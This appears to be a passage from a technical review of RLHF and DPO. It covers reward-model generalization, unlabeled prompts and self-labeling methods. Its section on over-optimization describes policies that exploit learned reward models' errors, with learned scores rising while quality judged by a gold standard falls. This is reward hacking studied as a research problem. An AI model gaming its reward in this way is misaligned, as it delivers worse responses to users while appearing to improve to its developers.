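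Tan and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on repetition. They fixed the total number of training examples and varied only how many of them were distinct. One run might use every math problem once, while another would cycle 25 times through a subset one twenty-fifth the size. Each subset had the same distribution of difficulty, and every run presented easier problems before harder ones.

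With up to 25 repetitions of each problem, there was no significant loss on unseen problems. At 100 repetitions, the model clearly overfit. For a total of 50,000 examples, 2,000 distinct problems would therefore have been about as good as 50,000, while 500 would have been too few.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model is fine-tuned to imitate worked solutions, more passes over a smaller dataset work clearly better than training on more distinct examples for the same number of updates. Because this method gives the model a complete solution to copy, the result is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

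Tan and colleagues' result is more relevant, but their reward came from checking answers rather than from a learned reward model. In theory, an almost error-free reward should leave the number of prompts as the main constraint, yet cutting that number 25-fold did no measurable harm. The number of prompts might matter even less with a learned reward, if that reward adds an error that more prompts can't remove. But repeating prompts could also do more harm with a learned reward, because the policy has more chances to learn the reward model's mistakes on them.

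Ivison and colleagues' longer runs don't settle this. They continued training with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model for three passes over the same prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, just when repetition began, and then fell. Performance on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass, before any prompt had come up twice, so that decline can't be due to repetition. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a general test judged by a model, kept rising through all three passes.

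### Isolating the number of prompts

The table shows what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Distinct prompts | Subject mix | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO and PPO | More for PPO | Same | Algorithm, fresh responses |
| Ivison and colleagues, math test | Nominally equal | Changed | None intended |
| Ivison and colleagues, general test | Equal | Changed | Fewer prompts familiar to the reward model |
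| Hou and colleagues, 200,000 prompts | Grew during training | Same | Training steps |
| Shen and colleagues, expanded pool | Six times as many | Changed | Prompt quality |
| Shen and colleagues, 10%, 20% or 50% of new prompts | Grew | May have changed | Prompt quality |
| Ye and colleagues, 10,000 and 60,000 prompts | Six times as many | Similar | Amount of training |
| Tan and colleagues, repetition | Up to 100 times fewer | Same | None, but no learned reward |

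To isolate the effect of m, the number of unlabeled prompts, a researcher would train one reward model, freeze it, and draw random pools of, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million prompts from a single large unlabeled collection. Every run would use the same number of updates and sampled responses, so runs with smaller pools would reuse prompts. Independent judges would then grade the policies on prompts outside all the pools.

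The design also needs one run on the reward model's n labeled prompts and another on n new prompts. These runs help separate the effect of pool size from the benefit of avoiding prompts whose noisy labels the reward model has memorized.

There seems to be no published experiment that combines a learned reward model, a wide range of prompt-pool sizes and a fixed amount of training, although a company may well have run one privately. Tan and colleagues ran most of this experiment, but with an answer checker instead of a learned reward model. Swamy and colleagues used a learned reward model and saw little improvement when they nearly tripled the number of summarization prompts, but two pool sizes can't show where performance levels off.

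A large lab could afford this experiment. Ivison and colleagues' standard PPO run took about 60 hours on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, and generating responses took more than 95% of that time. Testing four pool sizes three times each would take about a month on one such cluster. Each run would generate the same number of responses, so a run with a million prompts would take about as long as one with a thousand.

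A check that takes less compute is to compare any trained policy's average learned reward on the training prompts with its average on new prompts of the same kind. A large gap means that the policy has fitted the particular prompts it trained on, and a larger pool of prompts might help. If the two averages are nearly equal, the policy already generalizes well across prompts, and more prompts of the same kind will probably add little.

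## How well reward models score unfamiliar prompts and responses

Training on unlabeled prompts can help only if the reward model ranks the policy's responses to them well enough. Those responses can be unfamiliar for two reasons. In a prompt shift, the questions change, for example from South African politics to Kenyan politics or algebra. In a response shift, the questions stay the same but the answers change, because a different model wrote them or training has altered the policy. The coverage coefficient of Tang and colleagues has a factor for each shift.

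RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ both face a response shift because they use the reward model to score new responses. Only RMB-PO+, which adds unlabeled prompts, can also face a prompt shift. A reward model that fails on new wording is therefore a problem for two-stage RLHF in general, but using unlabeled prompts makes it particularly important that the model also handles new subjects.

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of labeled test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and label noise keeps even a perfect reward model below 100%.

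### From one preference dataset to another

Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit rewards from the same three networks (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on the same comparisons, taken from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (people's judgments of conversations with Anthropic's Claude) or Chatbot Arena (users' votes between two chatbots). They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

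Across the nine combinations of network and training set, explicit rewards averaged 76.6% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 66.3% on the others, a drop of about 10 points. Implicit rewards averaged 76.7% and 63.5%, a drop of about 13 points.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. This table gives Gemma-2B's accuracy on three of them, with the explicit reward first and the implicit reward second.

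| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 / 74.2 | 58.0 / 56.8 | 74.4 / 71.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 70.8 | 67.4 / 62.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2 / 67.0 | 54.2 / 52.4 | 74.1 / 72.9 |

Numbers in the same column share the same test pairs and label noise. On Chatbot Arena, the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback was as accurate as the one trained on Arena's votes. UltraFeedback has several times as many comparisons, which probably helped. On HH-RLHF, the same UltraFeedback model was 12 points less accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF.

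Part of that loss may come from differences between the labelers rather than from unfamiliar text. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and people labeled HH-RLHF, and the two may judge answers by different standards. A reward model that accurately learned GPT-4's preferences would score lower on HH-RLHF wherever the human labelers' preferences differed.

Lin and colleagues also ran two controlled tests with Gemma-2B. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The same group of people labeled both sets. For the response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which had gone through further preference training. GPT-4 labeled the new pairs. The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one in both tests.

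### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues got a different result for new subjects. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. They tested new wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. For new subjects, they used math and code pairs from the RewardBench and RewardMATH benchmarks.

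| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

When the wording changed, the explicit rewards averaged 66.5% accuracy and the implicit rewards 60.2%. When the subjects changed, the implicit rewards did better, averaging 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit rewards. On RewardBench's math pairs, the explicit rewards were barely more accurate than chance.

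The implicit advantage on new subjects is 22 points on one set of math pairs and zero on the other, so it may depend on how the benchmark pairs were built as much as on the subject.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 RewardMATH comparisons as training data. Both kinds of reward reached 97% accuracy on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but fell slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on UltraFeedback's general chat. This is the clearest case of a prompt shift making a reward model useless. A policy could not learn to chat from these scores, even if a developer added more chat prompts.

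Razin and colleagues trace the implicit rewards' reliance on exact tokens to how one training step changes the score of a response the model has not seen. With φ(x, y) again the network's summary of a prompt and response, suppose that training changes only the final layer. After a small step of size η on a labeled pair, an explicit reward for a new prompt x′ and response y′ changes by

η · g · φ(x′, y′) · ( φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) )

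where g is a positive weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The score rises if the new response's summary is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's.

For an implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares the two responses token by token, and each term's coefficient depends on the two tokens being compared. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match and can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as often happens in a paraphrase.

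In the extreme case where each response is a single token, Razin and colleagues prove that if neither token in a test pair appeared as a training response, training never changes the gap between their implicit rewards, and accuracy stays at 50%. Each token has its own row of weights in the output layer, and DPO adjusts only the rows for tokens in the labeled responses. If "Ramaphosa" and "Zuma" were single tokens and the only labeled answers, DPO would not learn whether to prefer "Ruto" or "Kenyatta" as president of Kenya. An explicit reward could rank the two names if the summaries already distinguished current officeholders from former ones. The proof assumes the summaries stay fixed, but real training changes them.

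A small experiment shows the effect with all weights trainable. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit rewards were both 100% accurate on unseen prompts with the same responses, but this was an easy prompt shift, because agreeing was always the right answer and a model could ignore the prompt. On paraphrased responses, the explicit reward stayed at 100% and the implicit reward fell to 2%, far below chance, so training had moved the implicit reward for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

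Razin and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. The pattern held when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when they gave the explicit reward the summaries of every token instead of only the last. Reliance on particular tokens explains why implicit rewards do worse on new wording, but the paper leaves open why they sometimes do better on new subjects.

The two studies conflict on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of math and code. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83% and the implicit reward 72%, whereas Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did better. The amount of data may explain the difference, if explicit rewards need more labels before they extrapolate well to new subjects. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, while Razin and colleagues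 used 2,000. When Lin and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena, their smallest training set, the implicit reward scored higher, 74% to 62%. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the number of labels, and their training settings also differed.

### Testing the explanations on Reddit summaries

In these tests, a reward model judges fixed pairs. Swamy and colleagues instead evaluated the trained policy, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same comparisons. The standard and two-stage versions both used DPO with the same settings, so they differed only in their data. GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 test posts, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

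The two-stage version performed clearly better, even with the same number of training steps. A second pass of ordinary DPO over the comparisons didn't close the gap. Swamy and colleagues then considered six explanations for it.

| Explanation for the two-stage advantage | Test or argument | New prompts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Information theory | No | Samples add no human judgment |
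| DPO fails to stay close enough to the reference policy | Same form of penalty in both versions | No | Advantage remained |
| Redundant samples make optimization easier | Added posts from the fine-tuning dataset | Yes | Almost no improvement |
| Explicit rewards make better use of varied data | Trained on samples from a single policy | No | Advantage remained |
| Explicit rewards generalize better to unfamiliar responses | Compared three kinds of reward | No | True, but they also do better on familiar ones |
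| Judging a summary is simpler than writing one | Two tasks designed to remove the difference | No | Advantage nearly or fully disappeared |

Only the third test used new prompts, so the main result comes from new responses to labeled prompts. The new prompts had no preference labels, but they came from the 117,000 posts with human-written summaries. Both the policy and the reward model had already trained on those posts before any training on comparisons. The test therefore shows that more prompts of a familiar kind added little, but it can't show what prompts on new subjects would do.

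The fifth test is the most relevant to reward accuracy. Besides the explicit reward and DPO's implicit reward, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind, which uses the policy's log probability without a reference policy. On held-out comparisons, the explicit reward fitted the labels best, the reward without a reference policy came next and DPO's implicit reward came last. They then used each reward to pick the best of N summaries sampled from a policy. The quality of the chosen summaries followed the same order as N grew.

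Explicit rewards were already better on familiar data, so their lead on new samples can be explained without any special ability to extrapolate. The three studies disagree about how general this advantage on familiar data is. Lin and colleagues found no average difference on familiar data, while Razin and colleagues found a large difference for chat and none for math.

To test the sixth explanation, Swamy and colleagues shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing a summary about as simple as judging one. The two-stage version then gained at most about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. Judging by this formula requires the reference summary, so a model that can do it can also write that summary out. Here the second stage gave no improvement. On the ordinary task, the two-stage version's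 lead stayed at 10 to 12 points even when they trained on much smaller fractions of the comparisons.

### Recent benchmarks with new prompts

Reward models have improved since these experiments, but newer tests still find large errors. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses in different styles for each prompt, then rewrote the prompt so that only one suited the user's situation. They also added two paraphrases of each prompt. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test is harder than most everyday use because all four responses answer the question, and only the user's stated needs determine which is right. Real users' needs do vary, though, and training on average preferences does little to teach a reward model to account for them.

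Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, started from a large pool of unlabeled prompts, as a developer using RMB-PO+ would. They selected the cases where two reward models disagreed most, had a stronger judge settle them, and ranked the models by the results. They found systematic failures. Because they chose cases for disagreement, a developer can use the ranking to choose a reward model but not to estimate how often that model is wrong on a typical prompt.

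*Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests new wording and new tasks separately, using a model that scores a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.002. When a model trained to score opening a drawer had to score closing one, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51. The training set was small and the model doesn't score language-model responses, so the size of the drop may not carry over to reward models that do.

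### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs can overstate how useful it will be, because training a policy against it makes responses it scores too highly more common. Past some point, the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 by using one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people and training another to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their result in terms of K, the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The gold reward grows roughly like √K, then declines once K passes a turning point K⋆.

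A simple curve with this shape is a√K − bK, where b reflects the harm from reward errors. The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when K⋆ = (a/(2b))², then falls back to zero at 4K⋆. Doubling b halves the peak gain and cuts K⋆ to a quarter of its previous value.

The number of unlabeled prompts, m, doesn't appear in this law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that K⋆ must also depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, which the 2023 law leaves out. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization in the original experiments. It also warns that combining several reward models doesn't eliminate the problem, because they may all make the same errors on unfamiliar responses.

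In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a four-billion-parameter policy was trained against a reward model of the same size that reasons before it judges. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from this reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings use the standard Elo scale from chess, the reward model would prefer the later policy in about 72% of comparisons, and the gold judge would prefer the earlier one in about 85%. The paper doesn't identify the cause or treat the gold judge's ratings as proof that people would like the later responses less.

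The other measurement tests a policy on prompts from outside its training data. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from checking each response against a list of criteria. A policy trained on medical prompts reached a gold score of 31.2% on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, at around step 240. Its gold score then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while its score from the training reward on the same kind of test rose to 72%. The policy was earning 98% of the available reward on its training prompts, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the decline. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

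### How much error cancels the gain

No published experiment seems to have made a reward model steadily worse while adding unlabeled prompts, so any estimate has to be indirect.

A simple model covers random errors. Suppose that the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, and that the learned score is true quality plus independent bell-curve noise. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, the reward model ranks a random pair correctly with probability

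½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

and picking the highest-scoring of several responses gives ρ times the improvement that a perfect judge would give. For Lin and colleagues' explicit rewards, 76.6% accuracy corresponds to ρ = 0.74 and 66.3% to ρ = 0.49. The shift to other datasets would then cost about a third of the improvement per prompt. Razin and colleagues' 51.3% on math corresponds to ρ = 0.04, which leaves almost nothing. These values are probably too low, because the model counts noise in the test labels as reward error.

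Random errors alone can shrink the gain but can't make it negative unless accuracy drops below 50%. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, can make it negative at much higher accuracy.

A DPO policy gains nothing from training on its own implicit reward, so the explicit reward has to add something the policy lacks. Lin and colleagues' averages on other datasets are mildly encouraging, at 66.3% for explicit rewards and 63.5% for implicit ones. Razin and colleagues' figures for new subjects are 62.1% for explicit rewards and 72.0% for implicit ones, which suggests that the second stage could replace a better ranking with a worse one. A less accurate explicit reward might still help if it made different mistakes from the policy's, but the policy would learn some of those mistakes too.

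One experiment connects reward accuracy to the results of training on new prompts. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on a different set of prompts. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The first DPO policy had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The extra rounds raised this to 13.9% when an explicit reward model scored the responses, but to only 11.1% when the scores came from the first DPO policy's implicit reward.

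On other datasets, the explicit reward for this model was 65.6% accurate and the implicit one 62.0%. A straight line through the two results would put the gain at zero when accuracy is about 61%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two points, the accuracy figures come from other prompts, and a win rate near 12% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a standard error of about one point. The experiment also has no run on the labeled prompts, so some or all of the gain may come from fresh responses. Still, the results suggest that a few points of reward accuracy can matter as much as whether a second stage is run at all.

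Tang and colleagues' bound gives another rough estimate. In the earlier worked example, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts lowered the sampling error by 0.096. With a coverage coefficient of 2, an increase in the typical reward error from 0.10 to about 0.15 would cancel that reduction. The reward error could easily rise that much if the extra prompts came from an unfamiliar subject, though an upper bound can't show that the policy would get worse.

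A developer could measure the reward model's error directly by sampling pairs of responses from the current policy on 400 of the unlabeled prompts and paying people to compare them. At $1.30 per comparison, the labels would cost $520 and give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The developer could also use them to check whether the policy's implicit reward already ranks those responses as accurately as the reward model does.

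## Direct preference methods that also use unlabeled data

A model that can rank responses can also supply the missing preference labels on new prompts, creating pairs for DPO training. If this works as well as two-stage RLHF, any method with a scorer and a pool of prompts can get the same benefit from unlabeled prompts.

These methods differ mainly in where their scores come from. A developer can use a frozen reward model, a reward model that is updated during training, or the policy's implicit reward.

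### A frozen reward model as the labeler

The most direct route has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the n human comparisons.
2. Draw a prompt, labeled or not, and sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Score both responses, and call the higher-scoring one y⁺ and the other y⁻.
4. Take a DPO training step on this pair, then return to step 2.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared this procedure with standard DPO and PPO on four tasks with known rewards, using small language models and 50,000 labeled comparisons. The first task rewards each different noun in a response, and the second rewards each word used from a list of 30. The third rewards text to which a larger language model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does. The fourth subtracts points for mistakes in step-by-step arithmetic.

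| Task | DPO | PPO with a reward model | DPO on reward-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Listed words | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Likelihood difference | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Arithmetic | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

Standard DPO and DPO on reward-model labels use the same loss, so the improvement comes from the new pairs. PPO also used a reward model and fresh responses, but it scored lower on every task. No run restricted the new pairs to labeled prompts, so the results don't separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new responses.

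The gain over standard DPO can disappear on ordinary preference data. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-5.2 compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. Standard DPO won 84.3% of comparisons, and DPO on reward-model labels won 81.7%. After training on UltraFeedback, both won about 69%.

He and colleagues also argue that DPO on reward-model labels is RLHF in another form. The two procedures have the same objective if the sampled pairs eventually cover every response the policy can give and all pairs are weighted equally. In their experiments, the two kinds of method gave nearly indistinguishable results at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Both inherit the reward model's errors, so switching the second stage to DPO doesn't reduce the risk from unreliable scores on new prompts.

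### A scorer that keeps learning

A frozen reward model can become less reliable as the policy changes. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons generally became less accurate on the policy's responses during the policy's training, sometimes falling to about chance (50%).

Their method, D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO), saves part of the labeling budget for use during training. It starts with a policy and a reward model trained on the same 1,600 comparisons, then repeats three steps:

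1. Sample pairs of responses from the policy, label them with the reward model, and train the policy on them with DPO.
2. At regular intervals, pick recent pairs on which the reward model's two scores are closest, and get true labels for them.
3. Update the reward model on the true labels only, and the policy on both kinds.

On the synthetic tasks, the policy trained on 16 to 32 machine-labeled pairs for every true label collected during training. On one word task, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach the reward that training on true labels alone reached with 300. It was more efficient on three of the four tasks but had no clear advantage on the arithmetic task. It also reached higher rewards on UltraFeedback with 500 additional labels from GPT-4, which cost $60, though AlpacaEval results showed no consistent pattern.

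These results show how much using the reward model to train the policy reduces the number of labels needed. Because D2PO keeps collecting new labels, the results don't measure how much unlabeled prompts add to a fixed set of labels.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with other scorers. The policy itself failed as a scorer on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the listed-words task. It did best on the likelihood task, whose true reward is a difference of log probabilities, much like an implicit reward. A separate DPO-trained model, updated only on true labels, did about as well as the explicit reward model. So the scorer didn't need to be an explicit reward model, but keeping it separate from the policy usually helped. The researchers suggest that training a policy on its own noisy labels makes it worse at scoring.

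### The policy as its own scorer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, nevertheless improved DPO-trained policies without a separate scorer. Each round of their method, DICE, works as follows:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with the implicit reward minus a penalty for length, β log( π/π_ref ) − α|y|.
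3. Choose α so that the highest- and lowest-scoring responses have about the same average length, and pair them.
4. Mix these pairs with pairs from the original preference dataset.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current policy as both the starting point and the new reference policy.

A DPO policy has nothing to learn from its own implicit reward if β and the reference policy stay the same, so any gain has to come from the other changes. The effect of resetting the reference policy is easy to calculate. If π_D is the DPO policy, the best policy for its implicit reward, starting from the new reference, is proportional to

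π_D · exp( log( π_D / π_ref ) ) = π_D² / π_ref

Resetting the reference therefore has the same effect as halving β, which strengthens existing preferences without changing their order.

Turning scores into hard win-or-lose labels can have a larger effect. Suppose the implicit reward favors "Ruto" over "Kenyatta" by 0.1 on the Kenyan question, a confidence of 52%. A hard label treats this slight preference as definite. If such preferences are usually right, training on many of them can strengthen a pattern that the policy had only partly learned, even on prompts where its preference was wrong. If they are usually wrong, training reinforces the mistakes.

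Most of the gain from self-labeling depended on the length penalty, which the developers added to correct the implicit reward's bias toward long answers. Chen and colleagues measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the judge's own bias toward long answers. Their starting policy, the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr, had a win rate of 12.7%. One round of self-labeling without the penalty or the original pairs raised it only to 13.3%. Adding the penalty raised it to 18.9%, and also mixing in the original pairs raised it to 19.0%.

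A second round brought Zephyr to 20.7%, and two rounds raised a Llama-3 policy from 18.2% to 27.6%. Further DPO on the original pairs helped Llama-3 much less and left Zephyr at 5.0% after two rounds. The gains from self-labeling didn't continue beyond three rounds. On HH-RLHF, He and colleagues found that one round of self-labeling lowered the win rate from 84.9% to 82.9% and moved the policy much further from the reference.

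All of DICE's prompts came from about 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons that the starting policy had already trained on. The experiments show that a policy can sometimes learn from its own ranking of new responses, but they don't test this on new prompts.

### Ultra-DPO

Ultra-DPO combines human labels and self-labeling in a single stage. He and colleagues first put DPO and RLHF in the same form. For one labeled pair, they consider the sum

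Σ over y in {y⁺, y⁻} of π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Moving a little probability from y⁻ to y⁺ changes this sum at a rate equal to the reward gap minus the gap in implicit rewards. The two gaps are equal at the best split, so the DPO loss substitutes the implicit reward gap for the reward gap.

The RLHF objective has the same terms but sums them over every response the policy can give. In this account, DPO uses true labels on a fixed set of responses, while RLHF uses pseudo-labels from a reward model on responses sampled from the policy during training (on-policy responses).

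He and colleagues predict different failures for DPO and RLHF. A DPO policy may do well on the labeled pairs but poorly on its own responses as these move away from the labeled ones. An RLHF policy may exploit errors in the reward model's scores as it moves away from the data the reward model was trained on.

The first prediction held on HH-RLHF. As the DPO policy moved further from the reference during training, it ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but its win rate peaked and then fell. The second failure didn't appear in the test of GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO's learned reward and win rate rose together. While both policies were still close to the reference, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

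#### The combined objective

The full problem has three parts: fitting a reward function to the labels, improving the policy on the labeled pairs, and improving it on on-policy responses. The third part has weight λ. To avoid training a separate reward model, He and colleagues replace the reward with the policy's implicit reward, as DPO does. The policy then maximizes

−L_DPO(π) + λ · E over x∼D and y∼π of [ sg( β₁ log( π/π_ref ) ) − β₂ log( π/π_ref ) ]

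D is the preference dataset, and sg means training treats the score as a constant. β₁ is the coefficient in the DPO loss, and β₂ sets the penalty on on-policy responses.

The replacement is exact only for the best policy on the labeled pairs alone. The third part of the problem moves the solution away from that policy by an amount that depends on λ, so the derivation needs λ to be small enough that the DPO solution is still approximately right. The derivation also applies the implicit reward to responses outside the labeled pairs, where the labels don't determine it. He et al. justify this second approximation by its results.

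Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and its labeled pair from the preference dataset, and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample two responses to the same prompt from the current policy.
3. Score each with the implicit reward, and subtract the average of the two scores.
4. Compute the self-labeling term, with a correction for any change in the policy since it produced the samples.
5. Update the policy on the DPO loss and λ times the self-labeling term.

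#### Results on two datasets

He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B with λ = 0.03 and used GPT-5.2 to compare each policy with the starting model. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss.

| Method | Source of labels or scores | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | UltraFeedback win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset labels | 84.33 | 69.07 |
| IPO | Dataset labels | 84.50 | 72.79 |
| DPO on fresh responses | Reward model | 81.67 | 68.94 |
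| IPO on fresh responses | Reward model | 83.43 | 74.81 |
| PPO | Reward model | 80.93 | 72.48 |
| RLOO | Reward model | 84.59 | 69.19 |
| GRPO | Reward model | 81.60 | 74.16 |
| Ultra-DPO | Dataset labels and implicit reward | 87.83 | 78.42 |

Ultra-DPO had the highest win rate on both datasets. It also beat DPO, 69.3% to 65.8%, with a Llama-3.1 model and a third preference dataset. On HH-RLHF, it took 27.9 GPU-hours, compared with 18.7 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO and its reward model.

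The other methods performed similarly overall. Training on fresh responses with a reward model had no consistent advantage over training directly on the dataset's labels. But the two-stage version clearly performed better in Swamy and colleagues' summarization results, so the benefit of fresh responses seems to depend on the task or the training setup.

Ultra-DPO trained on half of the HH-RLHF labels beat every other direct method it was compared with, even though those methods used all the labels. The implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs leveled off at about half the dataset, while win rates kept rising with more labels. He et al. conclude that the policy learns to judge responses before it learns to produce the best ones, and that self-labeling helps its generation catch up with its judgment.

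They also tested how well each trained policy's implicit reward agreed with held-out human labels. At large KL divergence, agreement fell below 50% for methods that trained on reward-model scores but stayed above 55% for Ultra-DPO. This suggests the human labels used in training limit how far the policy drifts toward the reward model's mistakes. But agreement is an imperfect measure of response quality, since DPO's agreement rose even as its win rate fell.

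Ultra-DPO draws every prompt from the preference dataset, so these experiments test new responses but not new prompts. The half-label experiment could easily have tested both, because the self-labeling term doesn't need labels and could also have used the prompts from the other half of the dataset.

#### What the self-labels contribute

When β₁ is larger than β₂, the self-labeling term pushes the policy away from the reference but adds no independent judgment of the responses. When β₂ was at least as large as β₁, the policy stayed close to the reference and its win rate was low. Lowering β₂ raised the win rate at first, but when β₂ was near zero, the policy moved much further from the reference and the win rate fell.

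The weight λ also has to stay small in practice. With the other settings fixed, the final win rate was 83.1% at λ = 0 and 87.8% at λ = 0.03. At λ = 0.05, the win rate peaked at 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at λ = 0.10 it ended at 2.2%.

The self-labels were not very accurate. On fresh pairs of responses to 1,000 held-out prompts, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-5.2 60% of the time early in training and 55% at the end. A large pool of unlabeled prompts might help the policy apply what it has learned more consistently, but it would also give the implicit reward many more chances to reinforce its own errors. The DPO loss on labeled pairs counteracts those errors only where the labeled pairs are informative about the new prompts.

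### Fewer labels and more prompts

Several other methods do use unlabeled prompts. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) began with 2,000 labeled comparisons from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the total. They trained a Mistral-7B policy on these with DPO, then ran three more rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the policy produced two responses per prompt, and its implicit reward was used to label the pair. To limit the damage from wrong labels, they softened the 10% of labels that looked least certain.

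The self-labeling policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.0% after the first DPO stage to 15.4%, without an explicit reward model. Zephyr, which started from the same base model but trained on 30 times as many labels (all of UltraFeedback's), scored 11.8%. The same kind of training reached only 11.9% with PairRM, an existing reward model, as the labeler.

The new prompts may explain only part of the gain, because Kim and colleagues didn't run the same rounds on new responses to the 2,000 labeled prompts. Some of the gain also came from longer answers. With Llama-3-8B, self-labeling raised the ordinary win rate from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the length-controlled win rate only from 24.2% to 25.0%.

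*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabeled prompts that each come with one existing answer. Its method, SSPO, learns a score threshold from the labeled pairs and treats each unlabeled answer as a winner if its score is above the threshold and a loser if it is below. Training starts with the labeled pairs and gradually gives more weight to the unlabeled answers.

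With 611 labeled pairs and 20,786 unlabeled answers, SSPO brought Mistral-7B to a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%. The best baseline trained on ten times as many labels reached 19.1%. On Llama-3-8B, SSPO reached about 15% with 611 labels, below the 16.7% of the best baseline trained on ten times as many.

A single threshold for all prompts is hard to justify in theory, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine how rewards compare across prompts. SSPO's score is the average log probability per token, so an ordinary answer to a predictable question could count as a winner and a good poem as a loser. The method may still work because many of the unlabeled answers are good examples to imitate. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the trained policy explained how to sew on a button in the same detailed, step-by-step format as an answer in the unlabeled data,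 a format it couldn't have learned from prompts alone.

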